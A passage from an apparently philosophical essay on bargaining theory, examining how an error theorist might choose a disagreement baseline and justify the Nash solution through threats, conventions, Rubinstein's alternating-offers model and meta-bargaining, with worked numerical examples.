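The obvious baseline is the status quo, which Nash used for the barter. If both men can go home with what they brought, it is also what would happen without a deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several other starting points that contractarians have used: a world in which everybody acts selfishly, a "state of nature" without government, and the rules people currently live under, which Binmore and the economist James Buchanan prefer.

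An error theorist can use the status quo as the baseline without believing that Bill is entitled to his book, as long as Jack would give it back, perhaps because Bill would call the police. But then the baseline depends on the facts about enforcement. If the police wouldn't come, the same reasoning supports (−2, 4). Someone who still insists on (0, 0) because the book is Bill's needs a principle about property that doesn't come from either man's preferences.

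Some parties have no status quo to return to. Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, describes two roommates who share the only available apartment in town and have to agree on who cleans and when to play music. If they don't agree, they still have to live together and will fall into some pattern of behaviour. Until we know which pattern, we can't say what either would get without a deal.

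### The outcome of the best threats

Nash's answer in 1953 was to let the parties choose the baseline themselves. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce 2007) summarises the method as a two-stage game. First, each party independently chooses a threat, meaning what they will do if there is no agreement. The two threats together determine the disagreement point. The parties then receive the Nash solution for that point. Each party therefore picks a threat for its effect on the final deal, knowing that the other is doing the same.

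Suppose Jack has borrowed Bill's book and Bill has borrowed Jack's hat. Each can threaten to keep what he borrowed. The table shows the deal that results from each pair of choices.

| | Bill would return the hat | Bill would keep the hat |
|---|---|---|
| Jack would return the book | (12, 5) | (14, 4) |
| Jack would keep the book | (6.5, 6.83) | (10.5, 5.5) |

Bill gets a better deal by threatening to keep the hat, and Jack by threatening to keep the book, whatever the other does. So both make these threats and settle at (10.5, 5.5) without carrying them out. In general, all the possible deals lie on the frontier, where one party's gain is the other's loss, so choosing threats is a purely competitive game. Nash showed that such a game always has an equilibrium, and that all its equilibria give the parties the same payoffs.

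A threat can be worth making even if carrying it out would hurt the person who made it. Suppose that nobody has borrowed anything, but Jack can do something that would leave him 1 unit worse off and Bill 10 units worse off. With the baseline at (−10, −1), the Nash outcome is (10, 5.67), so the threat gains Jack two thirds of a unit. Once the talks have failed, though, carrying out the threat would only make Jack worse off, so Bill may not believe that he would do it. Nash dealt with this by assuming that the parties have to carry out their threats.

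Abreu and Pearce (2015) later tried to do without that assumption in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*. In their model, the two parties go on dealing with each other while they bargain, as two countries do when they negotiate a trade treaty, and a threat is how a party behaves until they agree. There is a small chance that either party is stubborn and will never change its demand. A rational party can therefore imitate a stubborn one, demanding what it would get in Nash's threat game and carrying out its threat while it waits, and so secure almost exactly that amount. Abreu and Pearce add that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in a continuing relationship than in Nash's one-off game.

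The details of the model matter, however. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, modelled the bargaining over time, with and without binding threats, and got different results from the standard ones. They could recover the standard results only by adding assumptions, which they concluded had already been implicit.

This baseline gives Bill the most direct reason of his own to accept a worse deal. If Jack will keep the book, Bill will be 2 worse off without an agreement. But that reason depends on the forecast being accurate, and Jack has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

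### Braithwaite's musicians

Richard Braithwaite wanted a baseline for an arbitrator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to an ethical problem, in a 1954 lecture. Braithwaite's *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955) considers two neighbours who can hear each other through the wall. Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet. Each would most like to play alone. The two worst outcomes for each are silence and both playing at once, and of these Luke prefers silence while Matthew prefers both playing.

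| | Utility to Luke | Utility to Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Luke plays alone | 7 | 3 |
| Matthew plays alone | 4 | 10 |
| Neither plays | 2 | 1 |
| Both play | 1 | 2 |

The efficient arrangements are those in which exactly one of Luke and Matthew plays each evening, so the only issue is how many evenings each man gets. Braithwaite set a common unit of utility by assuming that each man would gain the same amount by switching from his safest strategy to the one that most restricts the other, while the other plays safe. On that assumption, 4 units of Luke's utility equal 5 of Matthew's. For the baseline, he supposed that without cooperation each man would try to do as well as possible relative to the other, so both would play every evening. From that baseline, the two gain equally if Luke plays on 17 evenings out of 43 and Matthew on 26.

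Matthew gets more evenings because he minds the noise less. If we keep Braithwaite's unit and his equal gains but take silence as the baseline, Luke gets 26 evenings and Matthew 17, the exact reverse of Braithwaite's split. Nash's threat game, like Braithwaite's method, leads to a baseline in which both men play, but it maximises the product of the gains, so Luke gets only one evening in 14.

People who don't already share Braithwaite's taste for symmetry have little reason to accept his unit. Luke could accept every preference in the table and still ask why gains from switching strategies should set the exchange rate between his utility and his neighbour's.

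### Threat advantage without fairness

Rawls made his remark about "threat advantage" while discussing bargaining solutions like Braithwaite's. Matthew's nine extra evenings are a good example of what bothered Rawls. Matthew gets them because he can put up with a racket, which seems to have nothing to do with how much time he should have at the trumpet.

An error theorist can't accept this objection, because error theory implies that no other division would be fair either. Noncognitivists and non-objectivists can still raise it, but the objection gives Matthew no reason to surrender his advantage unless he shares their disapproval.

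The error theorist can still ask whether the parties themselves would want to exclude threats. In the example with the book and the hat, they wouldn't both want to, because if each man promised to return what he had borrowed, they would settle at (12, 5) instead of (10.5, 5.5), which is worse for Jack. Both outcomes are on the frontier, so as long as making threats involves no loss in itself, the party with the better threats has no self-interested reason to give them up.

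Making threats often takes resources. People who expect to bargain from a position of strength may buy weapons, hire lawyers or pick fights in advance, and all of them might be better off if nobody did.

### A starting point without coercion

Gauthier used a non-coercive baseline in *Morals by Agreement*. Under his proviso, which he adapted from John Locke, nobody may improve their own position by making someone else's worse. Jack's plan to keep the book breaks the proviso because he gains 4 from Bill's loss. Bargaining should therefore start from (0, 0).

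An error theorist could not use the proviso if it were a moral premise, but Gauthier argued that rational people would accept it for their own good. One of his arguments concerns masters and slaves who could all gain if the slaves served willingly and the masters stopped paying for overseers and chains. They might agree to this, but once the chains had gone, the former slaves would have no reason to go on serving. A bargain that starts from coercion tends to collapse when the coercion stops. However, the masters could keep some chains in reserve, and as long as they can afford to, the argument gives them no reason to free anyone.

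Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, reconstructs another argument, based on the resources people waste by preying on each other. Suppose that two people will divide the benefits of society according to how well each would do in a fight, and that each can first use resources to attack the other. If neither attacks, each ends up with 3. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 4 and the victim gets 1. If both attack, each gets 2. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 2. If the division instead ignores anything gained by force, neither has a reason to attack, and both get 3. So both should prefer this non-coercive baseline.

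Against this argument, Koons points out that the parties could instead use a hypothetical baseline, based on how each would do in a fight given only their natural strengths and weaknesses, ignoring anything they had spent on weapons. Nobody would then gain by arming, so they would avoid the waste, but the naturally strong would still get more. The argument therefore gives people a reason not to reward investment in threats, but no reason to ignore threat advantage itself.

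He also considers whether weaker people could force a stronger one to accept the proviso. If two productive people would be better off without a strong, unproductive third person, they can join forces and exclude him. But this shows only that the third person can't claim so much that the others would do better without him, and it doesn't change the baseline.

An error theorist can therefore have a good reason to keep some threats out of the baseline. Whether Jack has such a reason depends on what he loses by making threats and on whether Bill can retaliate.

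### A guaranteed minimum

The philosopher Michael Moehler argues in *The (Stabilized) Nash Bargaining Solution as a Principle of Distributive Justice* (2010) that the ordinary Nash solution can't secure peace among people who deal with each other repeatedly, because it may leave someone with too little to live on. His stabilised version raises each party's starting point to a minimum standard of living, if there is enough to do so, and divides the rest by relative bargaining power.

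In his book *Minimal Morality* (2018), Moehler turned this into a rule of conduct, the Weak Principle of Universalization. It applies where people disagree deeply about morality, have no shared convention or arbitrator, and are prepared to fight. Under the principle, they should pursue their interests only in ways that let their opponents start from at least the minimum and gain more according to their bargaining power. He defends the minimum on grounds of prudence rather than charity. People who can't meet their basic needs will take what they need by force, he argues, and even the weakest person can kill the strongest, so a strong party who wants lasting peace should make sure nobody is destitute.

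This is close to what an error theorist would want, since it would protect the weak without any premise about what they deserve. *Morals From Rationality Alone?* (Messina and Wiens 2020) uses a formal model to test whether it follows from rationality.

In their model, two players, Rowan and Collins, repeatedly face a dispute over resources. In each round, each player acts on one of three rules: give Rowan everything, give Collins everything, or follow Moehler's principle. If they act on different rules, they fight, which destroys some of the resources. Suppose there are 100 units to divide, a fight would leave Rowan with 30 and Collins with 10, and Moehler's principle gives them 50 each. If both follow the principle, neither gains by switching, because switching would start a fight. So both players following the principle is an equilibrium, meaning that each is doing as well as possible given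 what the other does.

Moehler also claims that following the principle is the only rational strategy, which is harder to show. If Collins insists on everything, Rowan gets 30 by resisting and nothing by giving in, so a permanent fight in which both demand everything is an equilibrium too. Messina and Wiens offer an argument on Moehler's behalf for ruling it out. Collins can work out that Rowan will never agree to give up everything. Demanding everything is then certain to cause a fight, while following the principle does no worse and may bring peace. The argument works only if a fight leaves each player with something. If fighting were worse than getting nothing, surrendering everything would also be an equilibrium.

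More importantly, the argument works only because the players have so few options. Moehler considers only strategies in which a player does the same thing in every round. If the players can respond to each other's past behaviour, the folk theorem, a standard result in game theory, implies that almost any division both prefer to fighting can be an equilibrium, provided they care enough about the future.

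Even if we keep the simple strategies, the players could follow a fixed rule such as "three eighths to Rowan and five eighths to Collins". Both prefer the resulting 37.5 and 62.5 to a fight, so neither has a reason to deviate if each expects the other to follow the rule. The same is true of every fixed division that gives Rowan more than 30 and Collins more than 10. These rules make no moral claims, so Moehler can't exclude them as moralised.

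He could exclude them for ignoring bargaining power, because he holds that rational people have a fundamental interest in defending their interests as far as their capacities allow. Messina and Wiens reply that instrumental rationality requires only that people do as well as they can given what they expect others to do. If Rowan expects Collins to follow the three-eighths rule, it would be irrational for him to start a fight on the grounds that he is strong enough to deserve more. Bargaining power may help the players settle on one equilibrium if it stands out to both, but so might anything else that stands out to both, as Schelling's blackboard did.

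Moehler could instead make the weaker claim that rational people would prefer his principle to the ordinary Nash solution, but Messina and Wiens reject this too. The table gives two numerical cases, with Rowan's share first.

| | Fight | Minimum | Ordinary Nash solution | Moehler's principle, as Messina and Wiens model it | Raising Collins's starting point once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | (30, 10) | 20 | (60, 40) | (50, 50) | (55, 45) |
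| Case B | (50, 10) | 40 | (70, 30) | (40, 60) | (55, 45) |

In case A, the ordinary Nash solution already gives Collins twice the minimum. She has no need to turn to violence, so Rowan has no reason to give her more. Moehler answers that people have a second fundamental interest, in having the minimum as the starting point for bargaining and not merely as part of the result. But Messina and Wiens point out that the standard theory of rationality doesn't contain this requirement either.

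In case B, the ordinary Nash solution gives Collins less than she needs. Messina and Wiens prove that whenever this happens, Moehler's principle gives Rowan less than he would get by fighting. He therefore does better to let Collins attack, even if he is certain that she will.

That result depends on how they read the principle. They first pay Collins's shortfall of 30 out of the resources, then raise her disagreement payoff to 40 when they divide what is left, so the same shortfall counts twice. If we only raise her disagreement payoff to 40 and apply the Nash solution to the full 100 units, Rowan gets 55 and Collins 45. Rowan prefers this to fighting, so a believable threat from Collins would give him a reason to accept it.

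Collins may not fight, though. In the model, utility is proportional to resources, so she prefers the 30 she gets in peace to the 10 she would get from a fight. If 30 isn't enough to live on, the difference may mean little to her, and Moehler's worry is serious. But it gives Rowan a prudential reason only to guarantee Collins a minimum final share, not to accept Moehler's way of dividing what lies above that minimum. Rowan could prevent the violence by giving her exactly 40 and keeping 60, and nothing in his preferences favours 55.

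The floor also fails when people need it most, because Moehler returns to the ordinary Nash solution if there isn't enough to bring everyone up to the minimum. Somebody also has to define the minimum, and Moehler assumes that the members of society have agreed on it. Messina and Wiens suggest that he could defend his two fundamental interests by appealing to respect for autonomy, to a thin idea of fairness, or to evidence about what actual people are like. An error theorist could use only the last of these, and it would make the principle depend on how many people actually become violent when they are poor.

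### A baseline from the axioms

Vartiainen would have the axioms choose the roommates' baseline. He defines a solution as a pair of outcomes, the agreement and a reference outcome that replaces the disagreement point. He extends Nash's four axioms to such pairs. For example, if removing some options leaves both the agreement and the reference outcome available, neither should change. He proves that only one rule meets the extended axioms. It chooses both outcomes together to maximize the product of the two parties' gains from the reference outcome to the agreement.

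We can apply this to the barter by ignoring who owned what. If any of the nine goods can go to either man, the rule chooses (12, 5), in which Jack has the book, the whip, the ball, the bat and the hat, and Bill has the rest. The reference outcome is (−2, −1), in which each man has the goods that the other has in (12, 5). So Bill and Jack get the deal that Nash recommended, but we don't have to assume that Bill started with the book.

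Doing without a disagreement point removes one arbitrary input but makes the answer depend more heavily on another, the set of outcomes we count as possible, including terrible ones. If Bill and Jack could also destroy the goods, the reference outcome would be the destruction of all nine. That doesn't affect the agreement here, but in other problems an option that nobody wants could change the result.

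The solution also still depends on which axioms we choose. Vartiainen shows that if we drop the extended independence axiom, a version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies the remaining axioms. For the barter, it gives about (11.63, 5.12). If we drop symmetry, the parties can have any weights.

Bill may also question whether the reference outcome is relevant to him. Vartiainen treats it as what the parties would get if they didn't cooperate, and describes negotiation as narrowing the options until only the reference outcome and the agreement remain. But if Bill can keep his own goods by walking away, the reference outcome would never happen, so he won't care that he prefers 12 to it. The proposal suits the roommates better, because neither can leave.

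### Who counts as a party

Joan's arrival moved the Nash outcome from (12, 5) to (9, 6), although nobody's preferences over the trades had changed. Her household gets less if it counts as one party than if it counts as two. On the predictive reading, it counts as one unless she can block the deal separately. An arbitrator, however, has to choose how to count it, and both answers are easy to defend. Joan is a person with interests of her own, but Bill may reasonably object to giving up more because Jack has a sister.

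The same effect can leave people worse off when they join forces. If three people must agree on how to divide 12 units, and utility is proportional to what each gets, the Nash solution gives them 4 each. If two of them bargain as a single party and split what they get equally, that party gets 6, or 3 each. Harsanyi called this the joint-bargaining paradox, because we usually expect people to unite in order to get more.

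Parties can get more if they have something to fall back on. Koons gives an example of three people choosing between a scheme that gives them 2 each and one that gives the first two 3 each and the third 1.5. He judges the schemes by Gauthier's standard, the fraction each person gets of the most they could claim. If everyone bargains separately, each starts from 0 and can claim up to 4, so the equal scheme gives everyone half. But suppose the first two commit themselves to each other before talking to the third. Together they can secure 1 each without him, and they can have 5 each if he gets nothing. The equal scheme now gives them only a quarter of their possible gain from 1 to 5, so the standard selects the unequal scheme.

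Both results are "fair" by the same rule, and the only difference is who formed a bloc first. Koons calls this a model of how the tyranny of a majority could be rational. He also describes how a ruler might build power by making a deal with a few close supporters, then with the army, and finally with everyone else on terms they can't refuse. An error theorist can't object that the people who are offered a deal last have been wronged, and the theory gives those people no way to insist on bargaining as individuals.

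A larger population can also help the weak. Koons argues that as a society grows, each additional person usually adds less to what the others can achieve, and nobody can claim more than they add. In a very large group, the result approaches that of a competitive market, so the baseline and the choice among solutions both matter less. This holds only if people don't form blocs.

Another way to handle blocs is to leave the baseline unchanged. Ray and Vohra (2024) still maximise the product of everyone's gains over the disagreement point, but they treat what a smaller group could get by itself as a limit the outcome must respect, rather than subtracting it from the members' gains. They add an axiom to the standard ones to justify treating the two kinds of threat differently, so their treatment of blocs needs a defence of that axiom.

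Finally, some people affected by a deal have no say in it. Everyone else in Luke and Matthew's building can hear the trumpet, and Braithwaite ignores them when he divides the 43 evenings. Leaving them out is correct in a forecast if they can't stop either man from playing. An arbitrator could include them, but that would give them a veto they don't have. Luke might welcome this if the neighbours prefer the piano, but Matthew would have no reason of his own to agree.

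## Defending the choice by how rational parties would bargain

Bill would have a reason of his own to accept a gain of 12 if he couldn't get more by holding out. In 1953 Nash tried to show that Bill couldn't get more, by treating the negotiation as a game in which demands and threats are moves and each player cares only about his own result. If good play leads to the division that the axioms select, self-interest supports that division without any appeal to fairness. Economists call the search for such games the Nash programme, and *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* (Serrano 2004) surveys it.

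Binmore reads the axioms as guesses about how bargaining games end. An axiom is then true or false of a particular way of negotiating.

### Simultaneous demands

In Nash's own model, the demand game, Bill and Jack each write down a gain without seeing what the other writes. If some deal gives both men at least what they wrote, each gets his demand. Otherwise there is no deal. Suppose Bill writes 12 and Jack writes 5. If Bill had asked for more, there would have been no deal, and if he had asked for less, he would have got less. The same is true of Jack, so this is an equilibrium. But so are 14 and 4, 6 and 7, and every other pair of demands on the frontier. Even 18 and 8.5, which produces no deal, is an equilibrium, because neither man can make a deal possible by lowering his demand unless he gives up his whole gain.

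To choose among these, Nash supposed that the players are slightly unsure which deals are feasible. A larger demand then brings more if it succeeds but is less likely to succeed. Suppose both men expect to settle at (13, 4.5). If Bill asks for 1 per cent more, he overshoots the frontier by 0.13 of his units. If Jack does the same, he overshoots by 0.045 of his own units. This is equivalent to only 0.09 of Bill's, because on that stretch of the frontier Bill gives up 2 of his units for each one Jack gains. The same percentage increase is therefore safer for Jack, who will raise his demand until Bill has to lower his. At (9, 6), Bill can raise his demand more safely. The two pressures balance only at (12, 5). As the uncertainty shrinks, every equilibrium that leaves some chance of a deal approaches the Nash solution.

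This works only if the chance of success falls smoothly as the demands rise. Suppose two people are dividing a sum of money that is equally likely to be anything from $99 to $101. Any two demands of more than $2 each that add to $99 are an equilibrium, because asking for one more cent would lower either person's expected gain.

Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa thought that Nash's argument was ingenious and mathematically sound, but failed to see why it was relevant. Duman and Trockel (2020), in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, quote their doubt and add that nobody had checked whether the other equilibria, like the Nash solution, would survive a little uncertainty in a similar test. Duman and Trockel let the same pair of demands carry different risks for the two players. Nash's version gives both men a 90 per cent chance of getting what they asked for, while theirs might give Bill 92 per cent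 and Jack 85 per cent. With risks in those proportions, the demands settle at (14, 4), the weighted Nash solution that puts two thirds of the weight on Bill's gain. Other proportions support other weights, so every weighted Nash solution passes a test of this kind.

A defender of Nash can answer that two demands are either compatible or not, so there is only one probability to estimate, and two people with the same information should agree on it. Duman and Trockel's unequal risks look less natural than Nash's equal ones. But the equal weights come from assuming that the players share their beliefs, and rational people who know different things may not.

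The demand game also assumes that neither man can change his demand once he has made it. Binmore thinks this is hard to justify, because announcing a commitment is different from being committed. If Bill could bind himself before Jack said anything, he would demand almost 18, and Jack would do better to accept the little that was left than to refuse. If neither can bind himself, they will keep talking after their first demands clash.

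### Offers and counter-offers

Ariel Rubinstein modelled that kind of conversation in 1982. Two players are dividing a dollar. Player 1 proposes a split, and player 2 either accepts it or makes a counter-offer one round later. They keep taking turns, with no deadline, until one accepts. Both are impatient, so a dollar one round from now is worth only *d*1 dollars today to player 1 and *d*2 dollars to player 2, where the discount factors *d*1 and *d*2 lie between 0 and 1. Rubinstein allowed only credible threats, so a player can't threaten to refuse an offer that they would prefer to accept when the time came.

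Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, set out the solution. Let *x* be the share that player 1 keeps when proposing, and *y* the share that player 2 keeps when proposing. If player 2 refuses an offer, player 2 can have *y* one round later, which is worth *d*2 × *y* now. Player 1 has to offer that much and has no reason to offer more. The same reasoning applies when player 2 proposes, so

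*x* = 1 − *d*2 × *y*, and *y* = 1 − *d*1 × *x*.

Putting the second equation into the first gives

*x* = (1 − *d*2) / (1 − *d*1 × *d*2).

If both discount factors are 0.9, player 1 gets 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53 of the dollar. If player 2's drops to 0.8, player 1 gets 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71.

So far we have assumed that each player makes the same proposal every time. To show that no other equilibrium is possible, we consider the worst result player 1 could get as the proposer in any equilibrium, and the best result player 2 could get as the proposer. Player 2 will accept any offer worth more than waiting for that best result, which sets a minimum for player 1's share. Player 1 will refuse any offer worth less than waiting for that worst result, which sets a maximum for player 2's share. Together, these limits imply that player 1's worst result is at least the *x* in the formula. By a matching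 argument, player 1's best result is at most *x*. There is therefore only one equilibrium, in which the players agree immediately.

Going first is an advantage, but it shrinks as the rounds get shorter. Suppose the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.8 per day.

| Time between offers | Patient player's share when going first | Patient player's share when going second |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 71% | 64% |
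| A tenth of a day | 68.3% | 67.6% |
| Almost none | 67.9% | 67.9% |

In the limit, only patience still affects the split. The players divide the dollar in inverse proportion to their discount rates, the rates at which a delayed gain loses value. This is a weighted Nash solution that gives the more patient player more weight. We could measure patience before the talks begin, unlike bargaining power that we infer from the deal itself. Binmore stresses that these weights don't reflect skill, since both players in the model bargain as well as anyone could.

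The two men in the barter needn't be impatient. Suppose instead that each refusal carries a 10 per cent chance that the talks collapse and leave them with no deal. When Bill proposes, he offers (12.61, 4.70), and when Jack proposes, he offers (11.35, 5.22). Each offer gives the man who hears it 90 per cent of what he could propose for himself in the next round. The product of the gains is therefore the same for both offers, about 59.2. If the chance of a collapse is only 1 per cent, the offers are (12.06, 4.97) and (11.94, 5.02). As the chance approaches zero, both offers converge on (12, 5), the point with the largest product.

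The dispute over independence was about whether Jack could use the prospect of a gain of 7 as leverage. In this negotiation he can't, because if he demanded 7, Bill would refuse and offer him 4.97 a moment later, and Jack would take it. Only deals close to the final one affect what either man can credibly hold out for. So removing every deal that gives Jack more than 5 leaves the limit at (12, 5), as the independence axiom requires. Bill may still feel that only he has compromised, but that doesn't improve his bargaining position.

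Whether there is a single answer depends on details that look minor. Binmore and colleagues report that any division of the dollar can be an equilibrium if the players can divide it only into whole cents and both discount factors are above 0.99. They think that people usually notice a cent more readily than such a slight delay, so this may rarely matter.

With three players the problem is worse. In an example of Avner Shaked's, the players take turns proposing how to divide a dollar, and both of the others must agree. Any division can be an equilibrium if the discount factor is at least one half. Suppose everyone expects a certain split and one player proposes a greedier one. At least one of the other two would get less than half. If everyone expects that person to receive the whole dollar in the next round, that person will refuse, and the proposal fails. Serrano describes a procedure that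 restores a single answer by letting anyone who accepts an offer take their share and leave. But this is a different way of negotiating, and someone has to show that the parties would use it.

The outcome also depends on how delay affects the players. Suppose two players are dividing a dollar, and each loses a fixed sum per round instead of a fraction of the gain. If the player who loses less goes first, that player takes the whole dollar, even if the losses are nearly equal. When the frontier is curved, the outcome approaches a utilitarian solution as the rounds get shorter. This solution maximizes the sum of the players' utilities after each is divided by that player's loss from delay. Self-interested bargaining can therefore lead to the utilitarian solution, but Binmore sees no merit in it as a general forecast because it doesn't depend on what the parties get without a deal.

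### Delay, breakdown and the baseline

People may settle because waiting is costly or because they fear that the talks will collapse. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky 1986) compares a model of each kind. Both lead to the Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes small, but they require different utilities and baselines. If the parties fear a collapse, the right utilities are the von Neumann–Morgenstern ones, which reflect attitudes to risk, and the baseline is what each party would have after a collapse. If they dislike delay, the utilities have to reflect how each party trades a better deal against an earlier one, and the baseline is what each gets while bargaining continues.

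Suppose a firm and its workers are dividing 100 a week. Neither side gets anything during a strike. If the talks end for good, the workers can earn a certain amount elsewhere and the firm gets nothing. Both sides are equally patient and value money in proportion to its amount. The table gives the workers' pay first.

| What makes them settle | Workers could earn 30 elsewhere | Workers could earn 60 elsewhere |
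|---|---|---|
| The cost of the strike | (50, 50) | (60, 40) |
| The risk that the talks collapse | (65, 35) | (80, 20) |

In the first row, the other job affects the deal only if it pays more than the workers would get by bargaining. If they can get 50 by staying, a threat to leave for 30 isn't credible. If the other job pays 60, the firm has to pay 60 but no more. In the second row, the talks may end even if neither side wants them to, so the other job is the baseline and improves the workers' position whatever it pays. Binmore complains that labour economists routinely use the outside job as the baseline without showing that this is what motivates the two sides.

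The same distinction matters for the borrowed book. Suppose Jack can use it while they argue but would have to return it if Bill walked out. Suppose also that only delay makes them settle, that they are equally patient, and that the table of goods gives each one's daily benefit. The forecast is then still about (6.5, 6.83), as if Jack could keep the book for good. Bill could recover his book by ending the talks, but he would lose the 6.5 he gets from settling.

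### Procedures that lead to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Other bargaining procedures lead rational players to different outcomes. Hervé Moulin published one in 1984, which Serrano describes. Both players first bid a probability, and the higher bidder proposes a deal. If the other player refuses it, the winning bid is the probability that they get to make a final offer. If they don't get to make one, there is no deal.

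Suppose Bill wins with a bid of 50 per cent. If Jack refuses Bill's proposal, he has an even chance of making a final offer and taking the whole 8.5, so Bill has to give him 4.25 and can keep 13.5. But Jack could have bid 51 per cent, given Bill 9.18, and kept about 5.9. Each man has a reason to outbid the other until the winning bid is about 62 per cent, when whoever proposes has to give the other man 62 per cent of that man's best possible gain and keeps 62 per cent of his own. This is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, (11.17, 5.28). Each man's best deal matters here because he might get to impose it if he loses the auction.

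Binmore objects that the rules are unnatural. He asks who organised this game, where the referee who runs the lottery came from, and what makes the players obey. Under Rubinstein's rules, nobody gains much by speaking out of turn if the rounds are very short. This is a good reason to expect something like Rubinstein's game when two people just start talking, but a weaker one when they negotiate through an institution, since institutions have referees and rules.

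*Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014) introduces a procedure that can lead to either solution. Both players announce claims. Each then names the probability with which he would let the talks fail if the other insisted on his own claim. Whoever names the lower probability proposes a compromise. The other player either accepts it or insists on his original claim and risks the talks failing. The outcome depends on how far the players can retreat from their claims when proposing a compromise.

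If Bill and Jack can't retreat at all, they end up at the Nash solution. Suppose Bill claims 14, which would leave Jack 4, and Jack claims 7, which would leave Bill 6. Bill would accept up to a 57 per cent risk of no deal rather than settle for 6, while Jack would accept only 43 per cent rather than settle for 4. Bill can therefore force Jack to give way. Jack does better to claim 5, which leaves Bill 12. Now Bill would risk only 14 per cent to get his 14, and Jack would risk 20 per cent to get his 5, so Bill gives way. The man whose claim gives the larger product of the two payoffs wins each contest, so both moderate their claims until they meet at (12, 5).

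If the players can retreat as far as they like, they have no reason to moderate their claims. Each claims his best possible gain, and their contest over who proposes leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, much as in Moulin's auction. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn also let the players in Rubinstein's game issue risky ultimatums, where each player needs time to make his resistance convincing. The result then falls between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. In the earlier example of the European Union and the risk-averse country, the tariff would be about 0.36, compared with 0.33 under Nash and 0.38 under Kalai–Smorodinsky.

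How far a negotiator can retreat depends on facts such as his employer's instructions and how much he hates to concede. These are ordinary facts, so an error theorist can use them. But they vary from one negotiation to another, and the rule they support varies with them.

### Does rationality have to give one answer?

Nash's early argument relied on the assumption that the bargaining problem has a single rational solution. The economist Robert Sugden calls the general form of this assumption the principle of rational determinacy, and argues that it isn't true of all games. Two drivers who meet on an unmarked road can both keep left or both keep right. Each choice is rational for a driver who expects the other to make it, but being rational isn't enough for either to know what to expect. The demand game without uncertainty is like this, except that the players also prefer different equilibria.

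The objection applies only partly to Rubinstein's result, because he proves that there is only one equilibrium instead of assuming it. But he can prove this only after fixing who may make an offer when, how much each player loses from delay, and what each player knows about the other. If Bill and Jack haven't settled on a procedure, or don't know how patient the other is, the proof doesn't apply to them.

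The proof's standard of rationality also has awkward results elsewhere. Binmore imagines two criminals who swap drugs for money in small steps because neither can trust the other. Each step costs the giver a cent and is worth a dollar to the receiver. The person who makes the last step would do better to walk away. Foreseeing this, the other would walk away one step earlier, and so on back to the beginning, so they never trade. Binmore responds by supposing that people don't bother about a cent. Completing the trade is then an equilibrium, but so is cheating. In Rubinstein's game, the effect of the same tolerance on the division disappears as the tolerance shrinks to zero. So the forecast of what the parties will agree on is more secure than the forecast that they will carry it out.

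### From a forecast to a reason

Binmore compares the Nash solution to 2 + 2 = 4, where "the only issue is whether the result is accurate". He says that nobody should choose a bargaining solution like a ready-made suit. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein agree that their theory has little bearing on what a just agreement is or how a reasonable arbitrator would settle a dispute. Serrano thinks that a solution's foundation lies in the normative principles behind its axioms, and that a bargaining game which leads to the solution is too fragile to be a foundation. Serrano's view may be right for a theorist of fairness, but it gives an error theorist no basis for choosing a solution.

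A correct forecast does give Bill a reason of the required kind. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a collapse after each refusal, and Jack offers him 11.94. If Bill refuses, he has a 99 per cent chance of getting 12.06 in the next round, and that chance is also worth 11.94. He gains nothing by refusing, whatever he thinks of the division and whether or not he cares about Jack.

This is a reason to accept an offer, though, and Bill can act on it without a rule. Neither man in Rubinstein's game has to multiply the gains together or know about the axioms. A rule is useful when the parties want to avoid the negotiation or can't complete it, but then the forecast is a much weaker reason to choose the deal it predicts. Suppose Bill and Jack know that haggling would bring them to (12, 5) but reduce each man's gain by a tenth, leaving (10.8, 4.5). They would both rather have an arbitrator impose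 (12, 5) at once. But they would also both prefer any other deal on the frontier between (13, 4.5) and (10.8, 5.4) to haggling, including the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome. The arbitrator can use the forecast to rule out deals the men would refuse, but not to choose among the rest.

An arbitrator whose decision binds both men doesn't have even that limit. He may want to copy the result of free bargaining, perhaps because he dislikes interfering, but his preference gives Bill no reason to share it. If the men chose between procedures before they started, Bill would favour Rubinstein's, which gives him 12, and Jack would favour Moulin's, which gives him 5.28, so they would first have to bargain over which procedure to use.

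## Defending the choice by agreement on the rule or by convention

Economists call bargaining over which rule to apply "meta-bargaining". If it had a definite result, the parties could choose the rule themselves, so no theorist would have to choose it for them. Van Damme (1986) proposed a procedure for this bargaining in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*.

### Van Damme's procedure

Each party names a solution and claims whatever that solution gives him. If the claims are compatible, both parties get what they claimed. If not, they cross out every deal that would give either of them more than he claimed, and apply the same two solutions to the deals that remain. They repeat this until their claims are compatible. If that never happens, there is no deal.

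Suppose Bill names the Nash solution and Jack names the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Bill claims 12 and Jack claims 5.28, which is slightly more than they can have together. They cross out the deals that give Bill more than 12 or Jack more than 5.28. The Nash solution still picks (12, 5), because it satisfies independence. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution depends on each man's best possible gain, which has fallen by a third for Bill and by 38 per cent for Jack, so Jack's next claim is smaller.

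| Round | Bill's claim | Jack's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 5.28 |
| 2 | 12 | 5.12 |
| 3 | 12 | 5.05 |
| 4 | 12 | 5.02 |
| Limit | 12 | 5 |

Jack ends up with what the Nash solution would have given him anyway. If Bill had also named the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, he would have got only 11.17, so he does better by naming the Nash solution.

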